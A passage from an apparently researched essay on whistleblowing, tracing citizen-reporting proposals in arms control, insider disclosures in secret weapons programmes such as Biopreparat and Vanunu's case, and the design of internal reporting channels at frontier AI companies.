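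These writers also differed on whether to punish people who kept quiet. Clark and Sohn's two paragraphs create a duty to report but no penalty for breaking it. Bohn and Wiesner wanted to punish silence, as Melman did by 1962. Wiesner would also have required citizens to answer an inspector's questions truthfully, with a possible exception for heads of state.

Punishing people for failing to report violations has several drawbacks. As under the Soviet drafts, the prosecutor would normally work for the government that had broken the treaty. An engineer who hesitates for a year and then comes forward would be confessing to a crime, so a sensible law would have to pardon late reporters. People who fear prosecution will also report anything that looks odd, which makes the serious reports harder to find.

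Even without a penalty for silence, a duty to report helps people who want to speak by giving them a legal defence. In most countries, telling a foreign body about a secret weapons programme is a serious crime. If the treaty and national law both require the disclosure, a person accused of treason for reporting can cite the statute. A right to report would provide the same defence in court, but a duty also lets them tell colleagues that the law required them to report.

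### What people said they would do

Melman wanted to know whether the public would accept such a duty. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, organised a poll in six countries in March 1958 and described it in a chapter of Melman's book. Interviewers from the American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates asked the questions in person, except in Japan, where the newspaper Yomiuri conducted the poll.

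The first question was whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would make sure, through regular inspections, that no nation, including Russia and the United States, made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. The second was whether, if this organisation existed, they would favour "making it each person's duty to report" any secret attempt to make such weapons. The third was whether they would report to the organisation's local office if they themselves knew that someone in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

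| Country | People interviewed | For inspection (%) | For a duty to report (%) | Would report (%) | Yes to all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

Evan had expected support to fall with each question, as each asked more of people than the last. It fell in Britain, France, West Germany and India, but rose in the United States. Americans who opposed the inspection organisation often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while those who said they would report tended to talk about obeying the law. One said, "If it's a law, it's a citizen's duty to report." This is some evidence that a legal duty would make reporting feel respectable, at least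 to Americans.

The poll is much weaker as a forecast of what insiders would do. Its third question is about "someone" making forbidden weapons and doesn't mention the respondent's own government, so a respondent could easily have pictured a criminal gang or a foreign agent. Reporting a gang to an official body takes far less courage than reporting the defence ministry to foreigners. Yet Melman thought that evasion by a government, or part of one, was the more serious danger.

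The sample also came from the general public. A government that sets up a secret programme will prefer staff who believe in the work and have a lot to lose. Even if half the country would report such a programme, the share among its staff might be tiny.

Evan had his own doubts, because people act more reliably on opinions they hold strongly, and he thought few could feel strongly about an arrangement they had only just heard of. But he also argued that a treaty would have the force of law, and that public opinion tends to move in favour of a law after it passes. Melman replied that even if only half of those who promised to report did so, this would still be massive support. That is a fair point about public attitudes, but it does not address how a violator selects its staff.

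Evan also found that 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report, against 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat later concluded from this that scientists and engineers were the key group for citizens' reporting. They are the people most likely to recognise a violation, but the poll included only 51 of them, so the 84 per cent represents about 43 people. Evan pooled the six countries, so if many of the 51 were American, part of the gap may be there because Americans of all occupations were keen to report.

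Rotblat's account of the poll is more favourable than Evan's in other ways. Rotblat wrote that the samples matched the populations by age and sex, and that men and women answered alike. Evan reported that only 61 of the 250 Indians were women, and that 44 per cent of these women said they would report, compared with 69 per cent of the Indian men. In Japan, 43 per cent of the people interviewed were college graduates.

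### Rotblat's revival

Interest in the idea faded later in the 1960s. Bansak attributes this to the worsening Cold War and to the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without relying on people to report them. Joseph Rotblat revived the idea after the Soviet Union collapsed. He was a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He called the idea "societal verification", meaning any way of monitoring a treaty that does not depend on technology.

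Earlier writers had mostly considered general disarmament, whereas Rotblat wanted to abolish only nuclear weapons. He thought existing technology could verify deep cuts, and that verification that was 90 to 95 per cent effective would generally be enough for other kinds of weapon. Complete nuclear disarmament is harder to verify adequately, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail everyone else. He therefore wanted a treaty clause making it every citizen's right and civic duty to report violations, backed by national law in each member state.

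Rotblat also proposed that scientists' organisations keep a register of people with the relevant skills and watch for signs that someone had joined a secret project, such as an unexplained change of job or a sudden halt in publications. They would also look for laboratories that hired more young physicists than their declared work required. Rotblat classed this as whistleblowing, but much of it is observation by outsiders, who can notice that a colleague has stopped publishing but not know why.

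Earlier proposals by Szilard, Bohn, and Clark and Sohn would have paid people for reporting violations. Rotblat would have covered expenses and accepted that a reward might sometimes help, but he thought people should report out of moral obligation, and he hoped a wider loyalty to mankind would motivate them instead of money. He also worried that payment could encourage false reports. That worry is reasonable where a report is hard to check, but less so if the inspectorate pays only after it has found the weapons, as Wiesner proposed, because a liar would then earn nothing.

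He would have disregarded anonymous reports altogether. Before acting on a report, the inspectorate would look into whether the person had made it in good faith, and it might punish deliberate falsehoods. He had hoaxes in mind, which he compared to false bomb warnings on aircraft. He also saw that a government planning to cheat might flood the system with bogus reports to discredit it.

A rule against unsigned reports would probably do more harm than good. Inspectors can easily check an unsigned letter that gives a building, a date and a serial number, and the people in most danger are the least likely to sign. Melman's postal address would have received unsigned letters along with the rest. An inspectorate could rank reports by how much checkable detail they contain, and keep the sender's name secret if it has one. A hostile government could still forge detailed letters, but each would take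 some effort, and a series of letters that led inspectors to empty buildings would look suspicious.

The hardest disagreement concerns countries where people are afraid to speak. Melman conceded that inspectors would have to do nearly all the work in the Soviet Union, although he hoped that repeated public invitations might slowly change the atmosphere. Rotblat was more optimistic, citing Saddam Hussein's Iraq. He argued that if Iraq refused to join a treaty that nearly every other state had signed, the others would treat the refusal as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and Iraqis could report to them.

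Rotblat's argument gives Iraq a reason to sign the treaty, but it gives an Iraqi engineer much less reason to report to a monitoring office that the secret police are watching. A duty to report would therefore expose open societies more than closed ones, a problem worker committees also had.

### From the model convention to the 2017 ban treaty

Campaigners continued to include the duty in draft treaties. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and physicians published the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a complete draft treaty for abolishing nuclear weapons. Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations, and the group revised it in 2007. It requires individuals to report violations and gives those who do so a right to protection, but governments have never negotiated on it.

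Meanwhile, other specialists were moving away from insiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) kept Rotblat's phrase but applied it to information that people already share, such as social media posts and commercial satellite pictures. It ruled out relying on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". This approach is safer in closed countries, since a satellite can photograph a building without endangering anyone nearby, but it reveals little about research done indoors. The Princeton workshop's organisers add that the groups doing such work are mostly Western and tend to examine countries that the United States and its allies already distrust.

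States had a chance to write this duty into a treaty in 2017, when they met at the United Nations to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. A UN working group that helped prepare the talks had listed citizen reporting as a possible verification measure. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) urged the negotiators to include a "Rotblat clause", which would require each member state to protect citizens who reported prohibited activities and to make such reporting a duty. They thought insiders would be especially valuable for exposing weapons research. They cited the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu, who spent 18 years in prison for revealing his country's weapons programme, as a warning of what happens without protection.

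The negotiators did not agree to the clause. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they adopted that July, does not require citizens to report violations or offer protection or asylum to those who do. Instead, it relies on institutions. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state that joins must submit a binding plan with deadlines for eliminating its weapons programme, and an international authority chosen by the members will verify the elimination. The International Atomic Energy Agency then checks that the state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article 5 requires each member to take legal measures, including criminal penalties, to prevent banned activity by people or on territory under its control.

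Supporters of the clause have since tried to bring it in through Article 5. In *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute in 2022, Philippe and Mian proposed that disarming states include a Rotblat clause in the national laws that carry out the treaty. These laws could give the public a right to know, require people to report activities of concern, and protect whistleblowers. They cite Ireland's Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2019 as an example of a law that penalises omissions as well as acts, and a failure to report would be an omission.

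This route is easier than amending the treaty because one parliament can act alone, but it gives up much of what Clark and Sohn wanted. A national law can forbid an employer to fire someone for reporting a violation, but it cannot oblige another country to take her in, and a later government can repeal it. When Philippe and Mian wrote, the treaty's members had not yet designated an authority to verify disarmament, so a national law would have had to name another recipient for reports.

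## What insiders did in secret weapons programmes

No state has ever been bound by a treaty requiring its citizens to report violations, so the nearest test is what people did inside secret weapons programmes. Melman and later advocates of citizen reporting relied on the number of people such programmes involve. Rotblat argued that a hidden nuclear arsenal would need so many skilled people that a government would run a considerable risk of early exposure. The programmes described here test that argument but not the whole proposal, because nobody in them had a legal duty to speak or an inspectorate that could protect them.

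### Germany's hidden army

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force and paramilitary groups. The army evaded these limits from early on. It sometimes acted without the cabinet's knowledge, but government support for the evasion grew through the 1920s, according to Tscheu's *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (2026), a study of the treason trials that followed.

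Melman took his account of the methods from Emil Gumbel, a German statistician who had investigated the political murders of the period. Some factories made arms alongside ordinary goods. The organisers stored weapon parts in hollow walls and kept packaged sets of arms moving by rail between stations, using the freight system as a warehouse. Gumbel thought the government's part was crucial. He adds three conditions that made the evasion feasible in the opening of his paper, which RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) reprints: substantial popular backing, a dedicated group of soldiers and nationalists, and adequate techniques.

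Support for Germany's secret rearmament came largely from resentment that Germany had to disarm alone. Bergien (2008), in *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service*, finds wide support for the secret preparations, nationally and locally, and describes civil servants collaborating with the army. No reliable count exists of the Germans who knew, but there must have been many thousands. At a trial in 1928, the defence lawyer Paul Levi said that no Social Democrat in parliament seriously opposed illegal rearmament.

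Allied inspectors worked in Germany in the early 1920s, and their military commission had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. German liaison officers sometimes failed to turn up, which gave the head of a barracks or factory an excuse to refuse entry, and in 1922 crowds in two Bavarian towns stoned Allied vehicles. Even so, Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, report that the commissions uncovered all the significant breaches of 1920 to 1922, judging by captured German documents. They add that treaty violators may leave no written record. Inspection stopped for nearly two years after France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923.

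Ordinary people who tried to report arms took a much greater risk than the inspectors did. In August 1920 a new law required civilians to hand in their weapons. Maria Sandmayr, a housemaid in Munich, wanted to report a store of arms at a former employer's house, and apparently mistook the printer's address on an official poster for the place to report it. Word reached a right-wing militia, and she was murdered that October. Nationalists killed other suspected informers in the following years.

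In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported that the German army was working secretly with the Soviet Union, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann repeated the charge in parliament. Some of the evidence came from the aircraft maker Junkers, which was in a dispute with the army over its losses on a factory near Moscow. The government fell the day after Scheidemann's speech. But the co-operation continued, and the Allies withdrew their last inspectors a few weeks later.

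Most of the people whom the courts tried for exposing rearmament in print were journalists, who depended on what others told them. Tscheu examines four trials:

- In 1922 a Bavarian court gave Felix Fechenbach five years for passing news of paramilitary groups to a foreign press agency.
- In 1923 the supreme court gave Walter Oehme a year for reports that included a secret meeting about a border militia.
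- In 1928 it gave Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob nine months each. Jacob had written that many of the 80 soldiers who drowned in a ferry accident were illegal short-term volunteers.
- In 1931 it gave Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly Die Weltbühne, and his contributor Walter Kreiser 18 months each for an article about a secret air force.

The court told Küster and Jacob that they should have gone to the authorities first. Their lawyers answered that the army ministry never responded to such reports. The minister, Wilhelm Groener, privately admitted that under his predecessor it had been unclear who should receive a complaint.

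Officials thought most pacifist reporting was inaccurate, and prosecutors found that Jacob had relied on hearsay, but these judgements come from interested parties. The court declared all of Oehme's reports untrue, yet the army and the Prussian government had secretly agreed in January 1923 to co-operate on the border. Whether the reports were true made little difference to the verdict, because the court held that even a false report could give the Allies material to use against Germany.

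Historians disagree about how harsh the courts were. Critics have counted more than 1,000 convictions for treason and related offences between 1924 and 1927. Tscheu replies that such totals include ordinary espionage, and that the supreme court convicted only 11 journalists, most of them with Communist ties. Journalists generally served their time in a fortress, the mildest form of imprisonment, and amnesties often cut it short. Tscheu's correction is useful, but a count of journalists leaves out the murders, as well as the workers and servants who had seen the weapons.

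*The Importance of Whistleblowing in the IAEA Safeguards System* (Deiseroth, 2012) calls Ossietzky one of the most famous examples of societal verification. He is a better example of courage than of detection, because he was an editor with no inside knowledge, and by the mid-1920s the Allies already knew of most German breaches and partly tolerated them. The German foreign ministry worried instead that newspaper stories would turn the French and British public against concessions to Germany.

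Mild treatment under one government did not protect these men under the next. Kreiser had fled to France. The Nazis arrested Ossietzky within hours of the Reichstag fire in February 1933 and sent him to concentration camps, where he was severely mistreated and became gravely ill, as the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Carl von Ossietzky* recounts. He died in 1938. Guards shot Fechenbach in 1933, and German agents twice kidnapped Jacob from abroad.

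### Biopreparat

In 1928, the year Litvinov proposed complete disarmament to the world, a Soviet military council secretly ordered work on biological weapons. No treaty yet banned states from possessing them. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Western intelligence learned very little about this work between the wars. The first good sources were prisoners of war who had worked at Soviet military facilities and were questioned by German intelligence officers after Germany invaded in 1941. Much of what the prisoners said was useful, though some was wrong.

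The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development and production of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it but greatly expanded its own programme. From the mid-1970s a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, ran research institutes that tried to make germs deadlier through genetic engineering. It employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, and later estimates of its total staff run to about 30,000. Many employees did not know what their work was for.

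Outsiders had one strong clue, a 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Documents at the National Security Archive show that after newspapers reported the outbreak, American analysts re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted signals and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. For ten years foreign governments could suspect a breach but could not describe the programme behind it.

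In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, walked into the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France and asked for asylum. British intelligence flew him to England and questioned him over several years. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) credits him with first revealing the programme's colossal scale to the West. British officials believed him, and President Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Moscow.

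The Soviet leadership did not admit to the programme. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers that show senior officials debating the cover-up and rebuffing the protests. In January 1991 the Soviets let British and American experts visit four sites, where staff had removed or disguised much of the evidence. The public heard little of this. The Spectator (1993) was apparently the first British publication to print Pasechnik's name, more than three years after he defected.

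Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second most senior scientist, had long believed that the United States had a similar programme. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites and found no such programme. He resigned in 1992 and fled to America with his family. In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that he gave US officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's work. He had reason to stress his own part in a memoir, but the claim is plausible because he had helped to run the whole network, while Pasechnik had run only one institute. *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reports that Alibek's account also confirmed Pasechnik's.

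President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have again said that it was purely defensive. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from Biopreparat, its nominally civilian half. Zilinskas notes that none of the military officers who ran the programme has spoken except to deny it. Alibek was an army colonel, but he worked in Biopreparat. Even managers there were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. Long before anyone told a foreigner, though, they had learned some of the military's plans from army scientists who talked while working or relaxing with them.

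### Vil Mirzayanov and the new nerve agents

Mirzayanov spent 26 years at the Moscow institute that designed Soviet chemical weapons. He eventually headed the department that guarded against foreign spying, and tested the air and water outside plants for traces that a spy could collect. This gave him an unusually wide view of the work. Since the early 1970s the institute had been developing a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok.

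The chemist Vil Mirzayanov first wrote about the secret chemical weapons work in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, and lost his job soon after. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a fuller article in Moscow News. It accused the authorities of developing a powerful new agent while they negotiated a ban on chemical weapons. Negotiators had finished the text of the ban earlier that month. Vladimir Uglev, one of the chemists who had made the agents, later backed the account in public.

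Security officers arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets. His closed trial began in early 1994, but scientists abroad protested, and in March the authorities dropped the case. He later moved to the United States and in 2008 published the agents' chemical structures in a memoir.

The charge of betraying secrets gave outsiders good reason to believe Vil Mirzayanov, yet governments did little with what he told them. A leaked American cable from 2009 advised diplomats to avoid discussing his book. The Chemical Weapons Convention's members added Novichok agents to its control lists only in 2019, 27 years after the article appeared and a year after attackers used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England.

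### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear centre in the Negev desert, from the late 1970s until he lost his job in 1985. The centre employed about 2,700 people, of whom about 150 could enter the underground building where he worked. He smuggled in a camera and took nearly 60 photographs. In 1986, while living in Australia, he offered his story to The Sunday Times.

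The newspaper spent weeks checking Vanunu's account and had the nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby question him. Its experts inferred from his plutonium production figures that Israel had enough for 100 to 200 weapons, several times what most outsiders had supposed. American intelligence had already concluded that Israel had the bomb, so Vanunu's account changed estimates of the arsenal's size and sophistication more than it changed beliefs about whether the arsenal existed.

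Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and kidnapped him days before the article appeared. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel has still neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons. After his release in 2004, the authorities barred him from speaking to foreigners. Ellsberg's *Statement on Behalf of Mordechai Vanunu* called this ban an extension of his punishment and a warning to others. Barnaby's *Scientists, Whistle-Blowers and the Vanunu Affair* asked whether scientists abroad should help whistleblowers on trial. No international body had a duty to help them.

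### Comparing the cases

| Programme | People involved | How long it stayed hidden | Who spoke, and to whom | Were they believed? | What followed | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Many thousands; no reliable count | Partly exposed from 1920 | Journalists and politicians with informants, to the public | In part; some details were wrong | A government fell in 1926; rearmament continued | Short prison terms, murders of informers, Nazi camps after 1933 |
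| Biopreparat (Pasechnik) | Several thousand scientists and technicians; perhaps 30,000 staff | About 15 years | Institute director, to British intelligence | Yes | Private protests; site visits in 1991 | Refuge in England |
| Biopreparat (Alibek) | As above | Fuller picture after about 17 years | Second most senior scientist, to US officials | Yes | Confirmed and widened Pasechnik's account | Resettled in the United States |
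| Soviet and Russian nerve agents | No reliable count | About 20 years | Chemist, to Moscow newspapers | Widely, but governments stayed quiet | Treaty lists changed in 2019 | Dismissal, arrest and trial; case dropped |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | About 2,700 at Dimona, 150 with access | Suspected from 1960; details hidden for about 20 years | Former technician, to a British newspaper | Yes, after expert checks | Higher estimates; no change in Israeli policy | Kidnapping and 18 years in prison |

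Large workforces can evidently keep a secret for years. If Biopreparat had an average of 10,000 staff, they worked about 150,000 person-years in total before Pasechnik defected. An inspectorate therefore cannot rely on a large headcount alone to bring a secret programme to light. The case does not refute Melman's arithmetic, since many of the staff had little to reveal and all risked severe punishment.

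Insiders can keep quiet even when they are not afraid to talk. Melman also studied the Jewish underground in Palestine, which made and smuggled arms under British rule for about 20 years. Some of its workshops had 100 or more workers, yet experienced British searchers found no more than 1 per cent of the weapons. Former leaders told him that they knew of no proven informer. They may have made the underground sound more loyal than it was, but their account fits the German case, in which people kept quiet largely because they approved of what the army was doing.

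The insiders with the most to tell usually spoke after leaving the job or the country. Pasechnik was in Paris, Alibek had resigned, and Vanunu had lost his job and moved to Australia. Mirzayanov is a partial exception, since he published his first article while still employed, but he published his main one after his dismissal. An inspectorate that took reports only from current staff inside the country would have missed nearly all of these disclosures. Levi (2004), in *Protected Speech*, writes that someone like Vanunu in North Korea, Iran or Syria would never have had the chance to speak. The Soviet cases support him to some extent. Pasechnik needed official permission to visit France, and Alibek came forward and Mirzayanov published his main article only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

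One well-placed person could still change what other states knew. Pasechnik could explain what remained unclear after a decade of satellite pictures, and Vanunu's photographs persuaded physicists who had never met him. Jacob relied on hearsay and persuaded few people outside his own circle. The three differed in their access and evidence, which matter more to a monitor than the number of people who speak.

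Insiders' disclosures did not by themselves end these programmes. Biopreparat kept working after Britain and America protested, and Yeltsin ordered an end to it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Israel kept its nuclear arsenal. In each case the people who received the information either could not stop the work or had other matters to pursue with the government concerned.

Prosecuting insiders sometimes made their reports more credible. Ludwig Ebermayer, Germany's chief prosecutor, warned in 1922 that treating disclosures as treason would do more harm than the disclosures themselves, because it would suggest that the government had something to hide. The New York Evening Post drew that conclusion from the Ossietzky verdict in 1931. Russia's charge against Mirzayanov had the same effect. But an inspectorate should not treat a prosecution as proof that a report is true, since the German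 court also convicted people for reports it considered false.

What happened to insiders afterwards depended heavily on who wanted their information. Pasechnik and Alibek went to rival governments, which protected them. In *The Imprisoned Arms Inspector*, Wainwright contrasts Vanunu, who was then still in prison, with the Iraqi informants behind the British government's dossier on Saddam Hussein's weapons, who received safe houses and money. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of the kind the dossier had described. Governments may protect people who tell them what they hope to hear, which is a reason to make an inspectorate that answers to many states responsible for protecting insiders.

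### The secrets nobody told

These cases are on the list because somebody exposed them. It would not include a programme whose staff kept quiet and whose government never confessed or lost control of its archives. South Africa's nuclear programme might still be only a rumour if President F. W. de Klerk had not confirmed in 1993 that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since the 1970s, but no insider gave them the full story.

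Even the exposed programmes are only partly known. Russia keeps the Soviet biological weapons papers classified and its military biological institutes closed to outsiders, so nobody can tell how much of the programme Pasechnik and Alibek did not know about.

Some successes are missing from the record too. An intelligence service may protect an informant by never revealing that he existed, as Britain could have done with Pasechnik, and nobody can study a programme that a government dropped for fear of informers. The known cases show that long secrecy and decisive disclosure are both possible, but because of these gaps nobody can calculate from them what share of secret programmes insiders expose.

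## Setting up a reporting channel inside the company

Reporting a problem internally is often more likely to work at a frontier AI developer than it was in the secret weapons programmes, where an employee's boss already knew about the problem. An AI engineer's managers may not know that a team skipped a test, and someone with authority over the release could correct the problem the same day. Most insiders seem to try internal reporting first. *AI Companies*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites a 2021 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which three-quarters of the people who won awards for their tips had first raised the problem at work. AIWI is a non-profit that supports insiders and presses companies to publish their reporting policies.

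### Who may use it, and for what

A channel open only to current employees is cheap to run, but it excludes former employees, who are the freest to talk. Alibek and Vanunu both spoke out after leaving their jobs. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, as revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), covers employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. Under the policy, contractors should tell their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. A small data-labelling firm that depends on OpenAI's business may be reluctant to pass on bad news.

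Opening the channel to former staff and suppliers takes more of investigators' time. Former staff can no longer look up the evidence, and a supplier may use the channel to pursue a quarrel about an invoice. A company could limit this extra work by accepting reports from both groups only about things they saw while working there.

The company must next decide what people may report. OpenAI separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns", but the boundary is unclear. A deliberate breach of the company's rules on safe testing is misconduct, while failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, is listed as a safety concern. The engineer who finds that a biological-weapons test never ran could have her report handled on either track. If someone knowingly entered a false pass, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. If the team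 believed the old result still counted, compliance staff discuss the matter with experts in a process that the policy expressly does not treat as a formal investigation. When she reports, the engineer cannot know which happened, so it would be better to establish the facts before choosing the track.

Anthropic chose a narrower scope. The whistleblowing policy it published in December 2025 covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and leaves other misconduct to policies it had not made public, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic has since revised the policy, but its title still refers only to that framework.

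A reporting channel with a narrow scope keeps complaints about expenses away from safety specialists, but an employee has to work out which policy her concern falls under. In July 2026, Anthropic described three channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, an open forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's law on frontier AI, so staff would need to know whether the anonymous line also takes reports of breaches of that framework.

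### Who receives the report

Every possible recipient of a report has a drawback. A manager understands the work but may be responsible for meeting the deadline. The personnel department can handle complaints about bullying but would struggle to read a computing log. According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal from AIWI's campaign, it is not uncommon for reports to go to personnel staff who do not know how to handle them or, worse, to the managers involved in the misconduct, who then intimidate the reporter.

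The legal department has a conflict of interest, because the lawyers who hear a complaint must also defend the company if the person who made it later sues or a regulator inquires. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised this objection to OpenAI's original policy. Attorney-client privilege may also cover what an employee tells a company lawyer. That privilege belongs to the company, which may be able to use it to withhold the record from a court. Excluding lawyers altogether is also risky, because an investigator without legal advice may mishandle evidence or break employment law.

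OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) told staff they could raise concerns with their manager, HR, any member of the legal team or an anonymous Integrity Line. The 2026 revision puts the compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line and of tracking concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls this a partial fix, because OpenAI does not explain how independent the compliance team is from the lawyers and executives, and does not rule out claiming legal privilege over discussions of a report.

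At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about him go to Anthropic's president. The officer will understand a report about a missing test and has the standing to act on it, but he is also a senior executive of the company whose releases he is checking. Meta is drafting a similar arrangement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, all reports under Meta's planned procedure would reach the chief AI officer. That officer has an obvious interest in releasing models on time.

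A sounder arrangement would give the job of handling reports to a compliance officer whom a board committee appoints, pays and can dismiss. Lawyers would advise her but would not decide which reports to pursue. This is slower and more expensive, and directors who meet four times a year may supervise her badly.

### Protecting the reporter's identity

Reports can be confidential, meaning the people who handle them know who the reporter is but promise not to tell, or anonymous, meaning they never learn the reporter's identity. Anonymity encourages frightened people to come forward, but investigators then cannot question the reporter, and the company cannot watch for retaliation against someone it cannot identify. A two-way mailbox solves the first problem by giving the reporter a case number and password, which they use to log in later and answer investigators' questions.

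OpenAI's Integrity Line works this way, and the company says it cannot access the metadata that would identify a sender. It also promises to share names only with people who need to know. Outside the European Union, however, the policy does not require the reporter's consent before the company shares their identity more widely, which AIWI lists as one of the policy's gaps.

Anonymous reporting software cannot protect an employee if the contents of her report reveal who she is. If only four people can open both the computing log and the release record, an anonymous message comparing the two must have come from one of them. The recipient can protect her by ordering a check of every release that quarter, so that nobody can tell which release prompted it. Checking them all takes more work and may finish too late to stop the release she was worried about.

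### Investigation, deadlines and feedback

OpenAI says in its policy that it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report. Compliance, employee relations, security or the security team's lawyers then usually take the lead. The policy also lists leaks to the media and improper access to systems as security and confidentiality offences. An employee who found a problem in a log she did not normally use might hesitate to report it to people who also investigate improper access.

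Investigators also need technical knowledge. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said its investigators can consult its own AI experts under confidentiality safeguards, but it did not select the option for standing agreements with outside experts. Anyone at the company who can judge whether six more weeks of training invalidate a biological test probably works near the team that ran it. An outside specialist would be more independent, but would need vetting, access to the records and time to learn the system.

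OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. AIWI praises these commitments, but they appear in the policy's section on misconduct. For safety concerns, the policy promises only to tell the reporter when the review has finished. Even 30 days could be too long, since a developer can finish testing and release a model in that time. A better deadline would depend on the release date. For example, a small panel would have to decide whether to hold a model's release within two days of a report about it. A mistaken or malicious report could then delay a product, so the panel needs the power to dismiss weak reports quickly.

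Feedback reassures reporters and lets them point out mistakes, such as investigators checking the wrong log. Companies withhold details because a full answer may reveal a colleague's disciplinary record, but they can say which records they checked and what they changed without naming anybody. California law now requires large developers to give reporters monthly updates. AIWI found no promise of monthly updates in OpenAI's policy, though the company may send them in practice.

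OpenAI also says that it may contact a reporter 30 to 45 days after closing a case to ask about retaliation. It does this for "certain types" of concern, such as retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, so someone who reported a skipped test might not be contacted. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and no company earned any points for this in 2025 or 2026. The longer period makes sense because a manager can wait until the annual pay round to punish someone quietly.

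### Reaching the board, or going outside

Employees need a way to report concerns about the chief executive without going through the chief executive. Under OpenAI's policy, compliance staff may pass a safety concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The employee has no stated right to send it there directly, and no right of appeal.

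The two outside assessors disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate channel for reports about executives. The Future of Life Institute gave it full marks for one in July 2026, while AIWI found no separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders. They may have relied on different evidence. OpenAI said in its response to the institute's survey that employees can report to a board member or committee, but its published list of recipients includes neither, so an employee who reads only the policy would not learn of that option.

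The stated goal of OpenAI's safety track is to determine whether the right decision-makers are deciding with sufficient information. This test can catch a decision that went to the wrong person or that nobody made, but it helps much less when the right person makes a bad decision. The executives who put the release schedule ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring had both the authority and the information, so a reviewer applying the test could well have closed the case. A channel therefore also needs someone, preferably on the board, who can reopen the decision.

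The right to report outside the company at any time partly makes up for this. OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free" to report to an outside authority without notifying the company. It lists federal agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, but not journalists. According to the European appendix, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) added that staff are still forbidden to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

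Stating this right reduces a company's control, because a regulator may hear of a problem before the company has had a chance to fix it. It also gives managers a reason to answer promptly. For the employee, starting inside can be the riskier choice. AIWI reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. Three-quarters of the award winners also started inside. The two groups are not really comparable, but if they were, these figures would mean that internal reporting makes retaliation about six times as likely. An employer can hardly punish someone for a tip to a regulator that it never learns about. AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious.

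### How the companies compare

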